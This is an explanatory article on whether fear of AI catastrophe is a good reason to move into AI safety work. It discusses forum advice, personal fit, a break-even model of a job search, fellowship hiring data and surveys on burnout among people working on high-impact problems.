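# Anxiety about AI risk as a reason to move into AI safety work

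## Who asks the question, and what the advice says

Some people who believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe feel lasting fear or dread, which can be called AI risk anxiety. A person can believe the risk is real without feeling this anxiety, and the term doesn't cover worry about losing one's job to a machine. Many people with AI risk anxiety wonder whether to leave their job or studies for AI safety work, which is paid or volunteer work aimed at reducing severe harm from advanced AI. Research is the best-known part, but the work also includes policy, communications and operations.

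Career advisers and frightened readers have discussed the question for several years, often on the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. LessWrong is an older forum about reasoning and AI. A common answer on both is that fear alone is a poor reason to change career. Others reply that dread eases once people act, and that there may be little time left for caution.

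### The people who ask

In 2023 a content writer with an English degree asked on the EA Forum how to cope. She had first worried that ChatGPT would take her job. While reading about it, she soon came across Geoffrey Hinton, the AI researcher who had just left Google and was giving interviews about the dangers, and then a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone. After that she was afraid for her life. She spent a month looking for a moderate expert consensus and could not find one, which she likened to getting diagnoses from about thirty different doctors. By the time she wrote her post, she was spending every free moment on other people's predictions, and she found it hard to save money, look after her mental health or look for a job she liked. She also felt unable to help, because she had studied mathematics only up to GCSE, the exam that English pupils take at about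 sixteen, and knew only a little HTML.

Someone with a master's degree in machine learning replied that she was wrong about that last part. This person thought that people in AI safety explain themselves badly, and that a writer who honestly tries to understand the field in public does something useful. The suggestion was based on what she could already do, not on the fear that had led her to ask.

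Another case comes from a thread about timelines, meaning estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is AI that can do almost any mental task about as well as people can. People with short timelines think that AGI, or AI that does AI research by itself, is likely within a few years. One commenter's estimate had moved about twenty years closer in a few months, which the commenter compared to a terminal diagnosis. The commenter then started counselling and antidepressants, moved towards a career in AI, donated only to work on existential risk, went to more parties and spent more freely. The commenter said that the antidepressants helped, but didn't say the same of the career change. With so many changes at once, it would be hard to tell which ones had helped.

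*MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, a 2025 article by Frank Landymore that draws on reporting by Forbes, describes Alice Blair, who enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and does not plan to return. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had served in the university's AI safety club, sympathised. He told Forbes that if AI will automate your career by the end of the decade, each year at college takes a year from the short time you have to work. That argument does not depend on anxiety about AI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, thought AGI within five years extremely unlikely, citing the hallucinations and reasoning errors of 2025 models.

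Blair found a job in communications rather than research. Her story doesn't show how often students who leave university out of fear find work, because Forbes would be less likely to feature one who found nothing.

*arguments for and against me dropping out* is a more hesitant account, a LessWrong post in which a student who had finished one year at Georgia Tech tried to work out what to do by 2027. The student saw enrolment as a matter of degree. Effort on coursework had already fallen from about 65% of full capacity in the first semester to about 40% in the second, as AI safety organising took over. The plan for the next semester was roughly one class, so the alternative to leaving was to stay enrolled but do little coursework. The student's reasons for leaving were short timelines, dull introductory courses and the need for time. The reasons for staying were immaturity and the thought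 that AI safety is a hard problem, which a second-year student may not yet understand well enough to help with. The student admitted that the belief in short timelines was "pretty unprincipled", and had no concrete plan beyond working as a generalist.

One reader suggested an easier major, which would free up most of the week and keep the degree as insurance in case AI develops more slowly. This is an argument about career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and savings that let a person do more later. The post is urgent but contains very little dread. Some of what people call fear-driven switching may be closer to this, a belief about how soon AI will advance combined with an urge to act, which advice about managing anxiety wouldn't address.

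The question has probably reached more people since September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon left over concerns that Anthropic and its competitors were not acting responsibly. Eight days later, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026) said that long-simmering worries about AI had burst into public view worldwide. Many readers of such news will have no background or contacts in the field, much like the content writer three years earlier.

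### 80,000 Hours and its turn towards AGI

Anyone who searches for career advice on this subject will soon find 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people find careers in which they can do a lot of good. It publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. By early 2026, it counted over 10 million readers, more than 7,500 people advised individually, and over 3,000 who said they had moved to a higher-impact path because of its advice. Those reports show that people act on the advice, but not how the moves turned out.

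80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also gave much of its attention to other causes. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), staff announced that their new effort would go towards helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. They thought it plausible that AI companies would build AGI "within the next decade". The EA Forum version gave an earlier date, 2030, which is an important difference for someone starting a four-year degree.

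Staff explained their reasons in more detail on the forum. They wrote that AGI could come much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years before, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was a window to influence the outcome before laws and norms settled. 80,000 Hours would therefore do little or no new research on careers outside AI and set a higher bar for listing other jobs. It asked readers considering a similar change to check whether their actions matched their own best guess about timelines, and whether they should aim for results sooner. It also told them to consider their personal situation and fit, and said that not everyone should work on AI, even among people trying to do as much good as possible with their careers.

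Some readers objected. One argued that if transformative AI really was five years away, specialists in nuclear risk and biosecurity needed to do their best work in their own fields now, whether or not they accepted the timeline. A staff member largely agreed, and claimed only that the organisation's own next efforts would do the most good on AI. The exchange matters to an anxious reader with an established career because believing in short timelines does not by itself imply that they should move into AI safety.

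The organisation gave similar advice a year later. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in May 2026, its cofounder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and explained why not everyone needs to base their plans on the shortest timeline. A new graduate and a senior government official have very different amounts of influence today, so the best time to act is different for each.

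### Four things fear might do

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow once one asks what fear is supposed to do. It might draw a person's attention to a danger, provide evidence that the danger is real or that the person suits the work, or keep the person working.

Hardly anyone disputes that fear draws attention. The content writer would not have spent a month on AI forecasts without it.

Fear is weak evidence that the danger is real. In *here have a calmness video*, an EA Forum writer suggested that people around them were panicking at least as much through social contagion as through any assessment of the facts. Frightened people also post more than calm ones, so a reader who judges by the mood online will overestimate how common panic is. This is one person's impression, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to a newcomer who reads forums every evening. None of this suggests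 that the danger is small. The case for taking AI risk seriously rests on arguments about the technology, such as 80,000 Hours' arguments about the speed of progress, and a reader has to judge them on their merits.

People disagree more about whether fear shows that someone suits the work. Personal fit is how well a person would do in a role over time, compared with others who could fill it. It affects counterfactual impact, which is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened if someone else had taken the role. Someone poorly suited to a job that many good candidates want may make no difference by taking it, or may do worse than another candidate would have, however sincere their motive.

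People also disagree about whether fear keeps anyone going. In *sam's shortform* on LessWrong, sam described nightmares and constant rumination about AI and asked for tips on staying sane. Someone who was also anxious replied that they liked to imagine themselves as a character in a science fiction novel who does useful things even though the situation is grim. They said this was motivating, though it did not remove the anxiety.

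*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collected many such attitudes. The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people want them to. Nate Soares advised readers to use despair as fuel, since people only despair over things worth saving. John Wentworth welcomed the difficulty and compared it to a cliff with no clear way up, an attitude closer to eagerness than to fear. A writer called Valentine argued instead that if your body has gone into emergency mode and nothing you do in the next few minutes will affect your survival, you are not perceiving reality accurately. Scammell and DivineMango did not try to settle which attitude is right, and warned that an approach which is great for one person may be bad for another.

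### The advice in three claims

The advice against switching out of fear comes down to three claims:

- Fear is no evidence of fit.
- People who change career out of fear are likely to burn out, that is, to end up exhausted and without motivation after prolonged strain.
- Fear makes their work worse.

This advice combines points from several authors, most of whom were writing about slightly different topics. As a whole, it is not the official position of 80,000 Hours, which urges many of its readers to move into AI safety work soon.

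How strongly someone fears AI is weak evidence of their fit for a given job, since a machine learning engineer and a content writer can be equally afraid. 80,000 Hours lists fit among the factors to weigh, separately from how urgent the problem is. Some people can test their fit through a fellowship, a funded, fixed-term place for training or research that is often the first step into the field.

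Advice about burnout usually warns about pace. In an essay summarised by Scammell and DivineMango, Anna Salamon accepted that AI is an emergency in an important sense, but argued that most people would not help more by exhausting themselves now than by working at a pace they can sustain. Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, made a similar point in a June 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, published by 80,000 Hours, for which the two also drew on a survey of people working on existential risks. He compared nonstop effort to sprinting through a whole race, which ends in injury or burnout. He also said that constantly checking stressful news is a way of coping that stops the brain from getting used to what it fears.

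These warnings are about overwork and compulsive reading. They apply to fear as a motive only if frightened people are more prone to both. The content writer's evenings make that believable, but someone could also take a job out of fear and work sensible hours.

The argument about quality has a similar gap. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, makes the argument most clearly in *You will be OK*, a LessWrong post addressed to worried young readers. He wrote that even people whose job is to reduce the risk should not spend all their time worrying about it, both for their mental health "and for doing it well". This concerns people's state of mind while they work, not their reasons for taking the job, and Barak offered it as common sense, without data.

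### "You will be OK" and its critics

Barak's post also offers the best-known kind of reply to anxious people on these forums, reassurance. If a disaster you cannot influence has probability X, Barak advises putting your energy into the remaining 1 − X, the futures in which your choices still count. Americans and Russians lived this way during the Cold War, under a real chance of nuclear war. Where you have some control, as with road accidents, the advice is to take a sensible precaution, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then stop thinking about the risk.

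Readers complained that nobody could honestly make the promise in the title. In an addendum dated 1 January 2026, Barak explained that the title was partly a prediction, since he thought the most likely outcome was a vast improvement in most people's lives, and partly a working hypothesis to live by. One reader accepted the hypothesis but rejected the prediction as a reason for it. The reader argued that people avoid smoking and dangerous sports even though the worst outcome is well under 50% likely, so "probably fine" is not a good reason to give a danger little thought. Barak replied that the seatbelt example already covered risks a person can reduce.

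That answer matters a good deal to someone considering AI safety work. Barak's rule is to stop dwelling on what one cannot control, but this person is asking whether they could control a little of it. The rule helps with the dread but not with the career decision.

Another objection came from a young reader who felt adrift and was baffled to hear "you will be OK" from Barak, a Harvard professor with a well-paid post at a leading AI company, who probably had more savings than the reader could build up in ten ordinary years. The reader compared it to standing on a beach as a tsunami came in and hearing from someone on a hill that all would be well. Barak conceded that he was materially comfortable and agreed that a settled professor is safer in the job market than a student, but he replied that against extinction his position was worth about as much as a two-inch mound of sand.

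A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, emphasized young people's economic worries. Young people have to plan without knowing whether AI will change very little or almost everything, the commenter argued, and most of them lack the means to hedge, while the experts they would normally trust contradict one another. Barak agreed that he had addressed only part of what people fear, and perhaps not the most important part.

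The objection weakens the comfort more than it weakens the practical advice, and the young reader who raised it agreed that people should not act from panic or despair. But money does affect the choice. Someone with savings can leave a job, spend a few months finding out whether AI safety work suits them, and go back if it doesn't. Someone without savings who tries the same thing may be unable to pay the rent, and a frightened person is in a poor position to judge whether that risk is worth taking.

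## The case for putting personal fit before fear

Someone's savings determine whether they can afford to try AI safety work, but whether the attempt helps anyone else depends mostly on how well they do the job and who would have done it otherwise. People who make this argument seldom start from fear, but they warn against haste and a misplaced sense of duty, and frightened people are prone to both.

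### Haste and duty

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thinks AI could make this the most important century in human history. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he listed jobs that might help, from safety research to political campaigns. But he thought it "bad to rush into a mediocre fit with one of these jobs". He wrote that people should, if necessary, stay out of AI-related work while they build skills and wait for a great fit.

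His reason was that most of these jobs take judgment. Whatever someone works on, somebody else in the field will almost certainly think it useless or harmful, so it isn't enough to follow instructions and apply a narrow skill. He thought the difference between achieving nothing and doing enormous good depended on choosing the right job, being good at it and judging the risks well. He had also seen people harm their judgment by treating the work as a round-the-clock emergency, and he advised them to jog rather than sprint.

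Karnofsky's idea of waiting includes preparation. He thought information security might matter as much as alignment research, and AI companies were struggling to hire good people for it. A newcomer could learn from the many security specialists who work on other things, then move into AI. This takes time, and Karnofsky was writing about AI that might arrive in the coming decades, with a chance of more than 10% within about fifteen years. His advice is harder to follow for someone who expects AGI by 2029.

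Alex Lawsen, who then managed the career advisers at 80,000 Hours, described a mistake about duty in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the organization. People correctly see that a job is important and that more people should do it, then conclude that they must do it themselves. Some try for years to do work that suits them badly. Others correctly rule themselves out of technical research but decide that they are no use at all, although they could do plenty of other things well.

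One of Lawsen's examples was a superb programmer who hears that the real value lies in working out the whole alignment problem from first principles, and gives up programming to become a mediocre philosopher. Lawsen thought this was a bad trade even if the philosophical role matters more on average, because people differ so much in how well they do different jobs. He added that technical AI safety already attracts many people who are fairly good at maths and programming, but lacks people who are excellent at a particular role.

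Rodriguez pointed out that listeners might take this to mean that only brilliant people should bother. Lawsen replied that being great at a role depends partly on unusual interest in it, so someone who is poor at one job may be very good at another. He suggested looking for signs like enjoying the work and learning quickly, and told people who never feel successful to rely more on feedback from managers and colleagues. He based all this on patterns he had noticed in people who came for advice, and gave no figures for how often the mistake occurs or how those people fared later.

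In late 2022, a student who was leaving Stanford to work on alignment published *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* on LessWrong. The student objected to the habit of telling newcomers that they fall below some threshold of ability, since people improve and nobody can judge a researcher's potential after one year. A commenter replied that people who are excited by the work might well get better, but worried about those who do it out of obligation, and about "vague existential angst driving people to throw themselves into careers" that don't suit them. The commenter suspected that creative research needs some enthusiasm.

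Someone else in the thread, who found the angst familiar, didn't think it was vague. In their account, if you believe that everything of value will probably be destroyed, a holiday or a different career seems pointless because neither would change that. If you also believe that you aren't good enough to prevent it, you can neither do the work well nor allow yourself to stop. The comment describes how fear might keep someone in the wrong job, and it fits Lawsen's account of people who keep trying for years.

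A former researcher in the same thread wished they had given up on AI safety earlier. They were glad to now have a relaxed, well-paid job in practical machine learning. They suspected that blunt advice not to try would have helped them, though they weren't sure they would have believed it. They also complained that career guides for AI safety are written for the good of the whole project, whereas guides to ordinary professions tell readers how to look after themselves.

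But blunt advice is sometimes wrong. Another commenter had studied maths and computer science for about two hours a day for almost seven months when a senior member of the community told them, at a 2015 workshop, that they probably weren't smart enough for alignment. The senior member admitted the mistake two years later. The commenter had stayed only because other senior people encouraged them, and said they had not yet done much impressive research. If experienced people misjudge fit this badly, a newcomer's own guess can't be very reliable either, so it makes sense to try some of the work and be willing to stop.

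### A career change as a gamble

How good do the odds have to be before trying is worthwhile? An EA Forum writer worked on this with a simple model of someone who stops work for a while to look for a job in AI safety. It has five quantities:

- *c* is the cost of searching for a year, mainly lost pay.
- *n* is the number of suitable openings per year.
- *p* is the chance that any one application succeeds.
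- *s* is how much better the new job is than the old one, per year. It combines salary, donations and impact, all in dollars.
- *r* is the discount rate, which is higher for someone who cares more about the near future or expects AGI soon.

A job that yields *s* every year is worth about *s*/*r* today. The expected value of the search is then

value = *T* × (*n* × *p* × *s* / *r* − *c*)

where *T* is the expected length of the search, also discounted. The search breaks even when the bracket equals zero, which happens when

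*p* = (*c* × *r*) / (*n* × *s*).

Savings do not affect this threshold. Someone with more money can search for longer, which increases the expected gain if the odds are good and the expected loss if they are bad.

The writer's example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about 10% of her income and has saved enough for six months without pay. A failed search would cost her about $25,000. Because she can apply for many jobs, the cost side of the formula, *c* × *r* / *n*, is only about $690. If she thought the new job was worth $23,000 a year more than her present one (a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic), a 3% chance per application would be enough. With the writer's own figures, Alice breaks even although she will probably finish the six months without an offer. A move that is likely to fail can therefore be rational if the possible gain is large enough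 relative to the cost.

So far Alice has counted all the good done in the new job as her own, but her counterfactual impact is smaller. How much smaller depends on how talent is spread among the applicants. If the best are only somewhat better than the rest, Alice can expect to add about as much as an average applicant would produce in the job, however many people apply. In the writer's example, that is too little to make up for her pay cut and lost donations. If a few applicants are enormously better than everyone else, being chosen from a large pool suggests that Alice may be one of them, so her expected impact if hired grows with the number of applicants.

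Even then, too many people may apply. Alice gains by applying as long as her expected contribution exceeds $690, but while she searches she stops donating the $18,000 a year she would otherwise give. In one version of the model, the field does best with about 11,600 applicants, but people following their own interests keep applying until there are more than 178,000.

These totals shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The writer called the analysis back-of-the-envelope, and it assumes that employers can always identify the best candidate. It also treats applications as independent, which overstates Alice's chances, since whatever led to her first rejection may well lead to a second. Data are missing on how often people who attempt the move succeed and how talent is distributed among them. Without these data, the organisations that encourage people to switch can't tell whether they are finding rare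 talent cheaply or wasting many people's savings. One reader, whose donations all went to animal welfare, raised the further problem that moving into AI safety would take money from one cause and add work to another, and the model has no agreed way to compare the two.

The main result also holds in a much simpler example with invented numbers. Suppose a job search means giving up 60 units of good, whether or not it succeeds, and the job would produce 200 units a year for three years. If nobody else would have filled the job, success is worth 600 units, so the search breaks even at a 10% chance of success. The table shows what happens if another candidate was available.

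| How well the next candidate would do, compared with you | What you add over three years | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would fill the job | 600 | 10% |
| 50% as well | 300 | 20% |
| 80% as well | 120 | 50% |
| 90% as well | 60 | 100% |

In the last row, the person adds 20 units a year, and the search is worthwhile only if success is certain. For most people considering such a move, the quality of the next candidate will matter more than anything else in the table, and it is also what they know least about.

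Neither calculation includes fear. Two people with the same skills and savings face the same odds, even if one is more afraid. But fear can distort the estimates. A frightened person may overlook the candidate who would otherwise be hired, because the work feels too urgent for anyone qualified to be turned away, or may treat the cost of searching as trivial beside extinction. Someone who feels helpless may instead put their chances near zero without ever applying. The writer advises Alice to apply for a few jobs before resigning, and to stay in her current job if a major funder refuses her a grant for the transition. This advice works for both kinds of error.

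### Who gets hired

Some of the missing data can be filled in, mostly for technical research. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks* estimated that fewer than 10,000 people were working full-time to reduce these risks, and pointed readers to more than 300 open jobs. It presented the field's small size as a reason to join, since each additional person matters more. A small field also has fewer vacancies.

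Fellowships have grown quickly. An EA Forum commenter who had collected figures on the workforce cited a projection, from people who run these programmes, of 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, plus about 300 in other kinds of work. Many of these places are short or part-time, and of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 21.5% had done more than one of the nine. A fellowship is therefore much easier to get than a permanent job, though fellows may have to apply for something else a few months later.

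The nonprofit MATS Research runs the best documented of these programmes. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasted ten weeks and offered a stipend of $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS also moved to three cohorts a year. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, each cohort has about 120 fellows, which would make roughly 360 places a year.

These places have become much harder to get. The same EA Forum commenter put the acceptance rate at about 15% around 2024 and 4–7% more recently. Another forum writer, citing MATS, reported that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers in the field grew only 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, applications would rise almost sixfold and the number of researchers would roughly double. These figures are secondhand, but both sets suggest that a newcomer's odds are falling.

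It is less clear what happens to the people who get in. In a 2024 survey, MATS found that 54% of responding alumni had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. The other 46% didn't all fail, because some will have gone on to a doctorate or further research without applying for a job. Many fellows stay on after the main programme. MATS reported that 50 applied for an extension in spring 2024 and 36 were accepted, but they generally had to bring a grant from an outside funder.

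The forum commenter also relayed outcomes for 18 fellows five months after their extension. Six were doing independent research, four were in doctoral programmes, three worked at established organisations, and three were unemployed. The sample is tiny, and these fellows had already passed two rounds of selection. Larger surveys have a different weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analysed one with 123 respondents, who chose to reply and were disproportionately the successful alumni. None of these figures covers the applicants MATS rejected, who must by now include most of the people who try.

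Hiring practices explain part of the difficulty. At the end of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations often had money for more staff but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they hired people who needed little supervision. The strongest point in a candidate's favour was that a trusted colleague had already worked with them. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports similar findings from interviews covering research, policy and communications. These employers wanted people who had a strong record, could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Concern about the danger therefore helps candidates who also have a record of good work.

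AI is raising the standard. The managers Teichman spoke to found that senior engineers got far more from AI tools than juniors did, because the seniors could recognise badly designed code. The managers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical tasks and more people who could choose research directions and supervise AI systems. Someone who leaves university now to become a junior research engineer is preparing for a role that these employers expect to need less. Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions, and employers can be wrong about their future needs, but this forecast fits how quickly AI has taken over coding.

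### Does a wide choice of roles help?

The main reply to the argument from fit is that the field now needs almost every kind of skill. One EA Forum post argued that anyone who puts impact first and cares about the far future should probably work on AI, and that it would be "pretty rare" for such a person to have no suitable role. Its examples included community building, coaching, project management, design and writing plausible fiction about AGI. The post also claimed that even most biologists would do more good by moving to AI.

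This has more support now than it used to. 80,000 Hours says people do not need to be technical, and asks for people who can build organisations, work in government or communicate. In *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), it called for more mid-career managers, who will be needed to check the output of AI systems and coordinate teams of people and AIs. It also called for people who like support work such as operations, which candidates neglect because it seems less exciting. Teichman's interviewees expected more demand for people who run projects across organisations or turn technical findings into policy.

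The reply is a good answer to the person in Lawsen's interview who thinks technical research is the only option, and it would have helped the content writer who believed her GCSE maths ruled her out. But being suited to some role is much easier than being hired for it, or doing it better than the next candidate would. A shortage may also be narrower than it sounds. In policy, Teichman's interviewees were mostly short of people with both subject knowledge and direct experience of government, and a frightened graduate can't get that experience by reading.

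Two people have described trying to enter by these other routes. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is by someone who took a master's degree, finished it with a good government internship, and then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, as well as to companies linked to an international report on AI safety. None of these applications led to an interview. A year after the internship ended, the writer was struggling to stay motivated and had fallen behind on the reading.

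The other person had spent more than twenty years in public health, mostly in government. In a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, they said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound to fit in. They replied that public health staff constantly make decisions with too little information. The view that former government employees don't fit in seems to conflict with what Teichman heard from employers, who named government experience as the biggest gap among policy candidates. Either employers need a particular kind of government experience, or some people in the field are bad at recognising what they need. Both would make a career changer's prospects worse than a list of shortages implies.

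These are only two cases, and people who fail have a reason to write about it, but they show that qualified applicants can fail to find jobs even when policy staff are in short supply. 80,000 Hours has written that it is often possible to spend about 100 hours reading and talking to people and then find a job. That may be true of the people its advisers meet, but the article gives no success rate, and the hiring evidence suggests that this approach works mainly for people who already have a strong record in something an employer needs.

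A wider range of roles improves a person's odds if it gives them more separate chances. Someone with a 3% chance at each of 20 unrelated openings has about a 46% chance of at least one offer. That figure doesn't hold if a single weakness, such as having no finished work to show, rules the person out of all 20. An experienced operations manager who is frightened of AI probably has better prospects than an equally frightened student with a talent for maths, but may not have considered applying.

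## The case that fear wears people out and harms their work

Suppose the frightened operations manager gets the job. The dread that prompted the application may persist after the manager starts work. If it does, then according to the usual advice, the manager will burn out and do worse work in the meantime.

### From alarm to exhaustion

In his interview for 80,000 Hours, Spencer Greenberg explained how fear might wear people out. Fear prepares the body to act against an immediate danger, at the expense of other functions, including digestion. In her summary of the interview, Rodriguez called it an alarm for "short bursts of drastic action". That suits a house fire, but a catastrophe from AI may be years away, and nothing a worried person does this afternoon will resolve it, so the fear persists. Therapists who treat people working on existential risks told Rodriguez that their clients can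 end up in a constant, low-grade state of emergency.

Someone in this state tends to keep watching the danger because that feels safer than looking away. Greenberg has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. Flying so often should reduce his fear, but he constantly checks the forecast and cancels if the weather looks doubtful. He learns that flying is safe if he has checked, so he has to keep checking. For the same reason, Greenberg warned against constantly checking the news. He guessed that at least 97% of the time people find no new danger and only remind themselves of one they already knew about. Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe, whereas AI may not be, but reading every update doesn't make anyone safer.

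People then struggle to rest, because they pick up their phones to unwind and find more of what upset them, or they feel too guilty to stop working. One person Greenberg's team surveyed wrote that the need in the world is "effectively unlimited", so the feeling of having done enough almost never comes. Another described swinging between frantic, anxious work and deep burnout with procrastination. Greenberg considered this a bad strategy even for someone who cares only about results.

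Greenberg accepted that many high achievers succeed on harsh motives, which Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast, calls "dirty fuel", but with psychological harm that may affect them later. He also did not recommend getting rid of fear entirely. He asked Rodriguez where she would set her fear if she could control it with a dial, a thought experiment from the psychologist David Burns. She would turn it down a long way, but not to zero. On this account, the harm depends on how strong the fear is and how long it lasts, so a fright that makes someone apply for a job may do no damage if it mostly fades within a few months.

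The interview also mixes several kinds of fear. Rodriguez said that fear of disappointing people and of being judged are among the things that drive her work, and admitted that she partly wants others to admire her for working hard. People have these feelings in many ambitious workplaces. Greenberg's account may describe them well but still be a poor guide to someone whose main fear is that AI will kill their family.

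### Bad decisions in the name of helping

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks AGI would very probably destroy everything of value unless people first solve some extremely hard problems. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), he nevertheless warned readers about "ill-advised counterproductive things" that people do to help. His main example was that people go into AI to make it safer and by default end up working mainly on capabilities, making the systems more powerful. He told readers to consider that they might be fooling themselves.

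Fear could make people more likely to move into capabilities work by mistake. A job at an AI company may relieve helplessness even if it doesn't reduce the risk, and someone desperate for relief has less reason to check. But Mowshowitz gave no figures for how often people drift into capabilities work, and people who feel no dread can do the same for money or interest.

He also warned against choices that are hard to undo. He recalled an earlier episode in which people, dozens of them by one account, acted on confident predictions that made little physical sense. He thought they had mostly picked up these predictions from one another. He added that a mistake is hard to admit when it would have very serious consequences. This warning may be the more useful one for career changers, because someone who has given up a degree or a pension to work on AI safety has a strong reason not to notice that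 the new job is achieving nothing.

Mowshowitz said he would rather go down fighting, and he was not telling others to stay out of AI safety work. He wanted worried people to stay sane, healthy and solvent in case they later got a chance to make a real difference.

Some testimony suggests that fear harms judgment. A 21-year-old on LessWrong described living in fight-or-flight mode about AI, becoming depressed and going through a breakup. After much meditation and coaching, this person reported more energy and better judgment, and said the earlier state had "really harmed my rational thinking". One reader discussing Valentine's claim that panic about AI is a false alarm thought his advice would once have helped them do good things rather than harmful ones, though they still considered the risk serious.

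Others in the discussion did not recognise themselves in his description. One thought AGI was likely to wipe out humanity but felt none of the panic he described. Another agreed that decisions driven by deep fear are often counterproductive, but disagreed that people must get rid of the fear before doing anything useful. This commenter thought it likely that almost all the good work in history came from people who were still coming to terms with their emotions. That seems right, and it makes fear a poor reason to reject an applicant. It is still sensible to put off a decision as serious as resigning until one feels calmer.

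### What Greenberg's survey found

Greenberg's team asked people who work on high-impact problems what psychological difficulties they face. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They worked on several causes, including AI and animal welfare.

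Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's organisation, posted an invitation on the EA Forum, evidently for this survey. It invited both current and former workers and told them the subject was psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had some to report.

The respondents ticked a median of six difficulties from a list. The most common were:

- trouble switching off after work (68%)
- imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough (60%)
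- some experience of burnout (59%)
- guilt (56%)
- anxiety or worry around their work (54%)

About half (52%) said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Greenberg concluded that the work is hard on most people without making them ill.

These numbers are rough. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, a figure near 50% from 80 people could easily be wrong by eleven percentage points in either direction. Respondents also judged for themselves how much their effectiveness suffered, and people who feel guilty about never doing enough may underrate their own work.

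A bigger problem for the argument about fear is that the published account does not compare people who entered their field out of fear with those who entered for other reasons. If 59% of both groups had burned out, fear as a motive would make no difference to burnout. The answers also can't show whether anxiety or burnout came first. Anxiety may lead to burnout, but someone who is exhausted and falling behind also has good reason to become anxious.

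Only 22% chose fear of death, their own or other people's, and 29% chose depression or hopelessness. Guilt and an inability to stop working were much more common. If dread of extinction were the main cause of exhaustion, more people would probably have mentioned it, although those working on animal welfare had less reason to.

An EA Forum commenter suggested that believing the stakes are enormous and that too few others are helping leads people to make big career changes and work hard, and also makes them anxious. If this is right, frightened people might burn out more often simply because they work longer hours, and it would be hard to remove the strain without losing some of the effort.

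A better study would ask newcomers about their motives before they start, then compare frightened and unfrightened people in similar jobs a year or two later. A coach who works with people in AI safety knew of no study on even the simpler question of whether they suffer from "pre-traumatic stress", meaning distress about a disaster that has not happened yet. According to the coach, researchers first studied this mainly in soldiers awaiting deployment, and others later applied the idea to climate scientists, whose distress grew as the evidence accumulated. The coach admitted to reasoning by analogy, which makes it plausible that people in AI safety suffer in this way but provides little evidence about whether fearful people do worse work.

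### Is it the fear or the job?

People in other demanding careers report similar problems. One EA Forum commenter used a chatbot to compare Greenberg's results with surveys of early-career academics and suggested that much of the strain comes from long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers. Most of the comparison's figures that can be checked against the original research are correct, but they often measure different things.

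Postdoctoral researchers are the closest match. In 2020 Nature reported that 51% of respondents to its survey had considered leaving research because of work-related mental health concerns. The more than 7,600 respondents were self-selected and answered in June and July, when the pandemic was closing laboratories and freezing recruitment. The chatbot also attributed rates of anxiety and depressive symptoms (39.3% and 26.5%) to this survey, but those figures do not appear in Nature's editorial on the results. According to the editorial, 23% had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their work, and another 26% wanted help but had not sought it.

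The best source on doctoral students is *Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 16 studies of depression, with 23,469 students, and nine of anxiety, with 15,626. These studies used screening questionnaires, which count someone only if their recent symptoms pass a threshold, whereas Greenberg's respondents could tick "anxiety or worry" for much milder feelings. In Nature's 2022 survey of graduate students, 70% of respondents spent more than 40 hours a week on their programme.

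| Greenberg's respondents | Nearest academic figure | Source | Why they are hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving research | Nature, 2020 | The postdocs answered during the pandemic |
| 54% had anxiety or worry | 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms | Satinsky and colleagues | A tick-box against a screening threshold |
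| 29% had depression or hopelessness | 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms | Satinsky and colleagues | A tick-box against a screening threshold |
| 68% had trouble switching off | 41% of graduate students were very concerned about work–life balance | Nature, 2022 | Concern about balance is not the same as being unable to stop |

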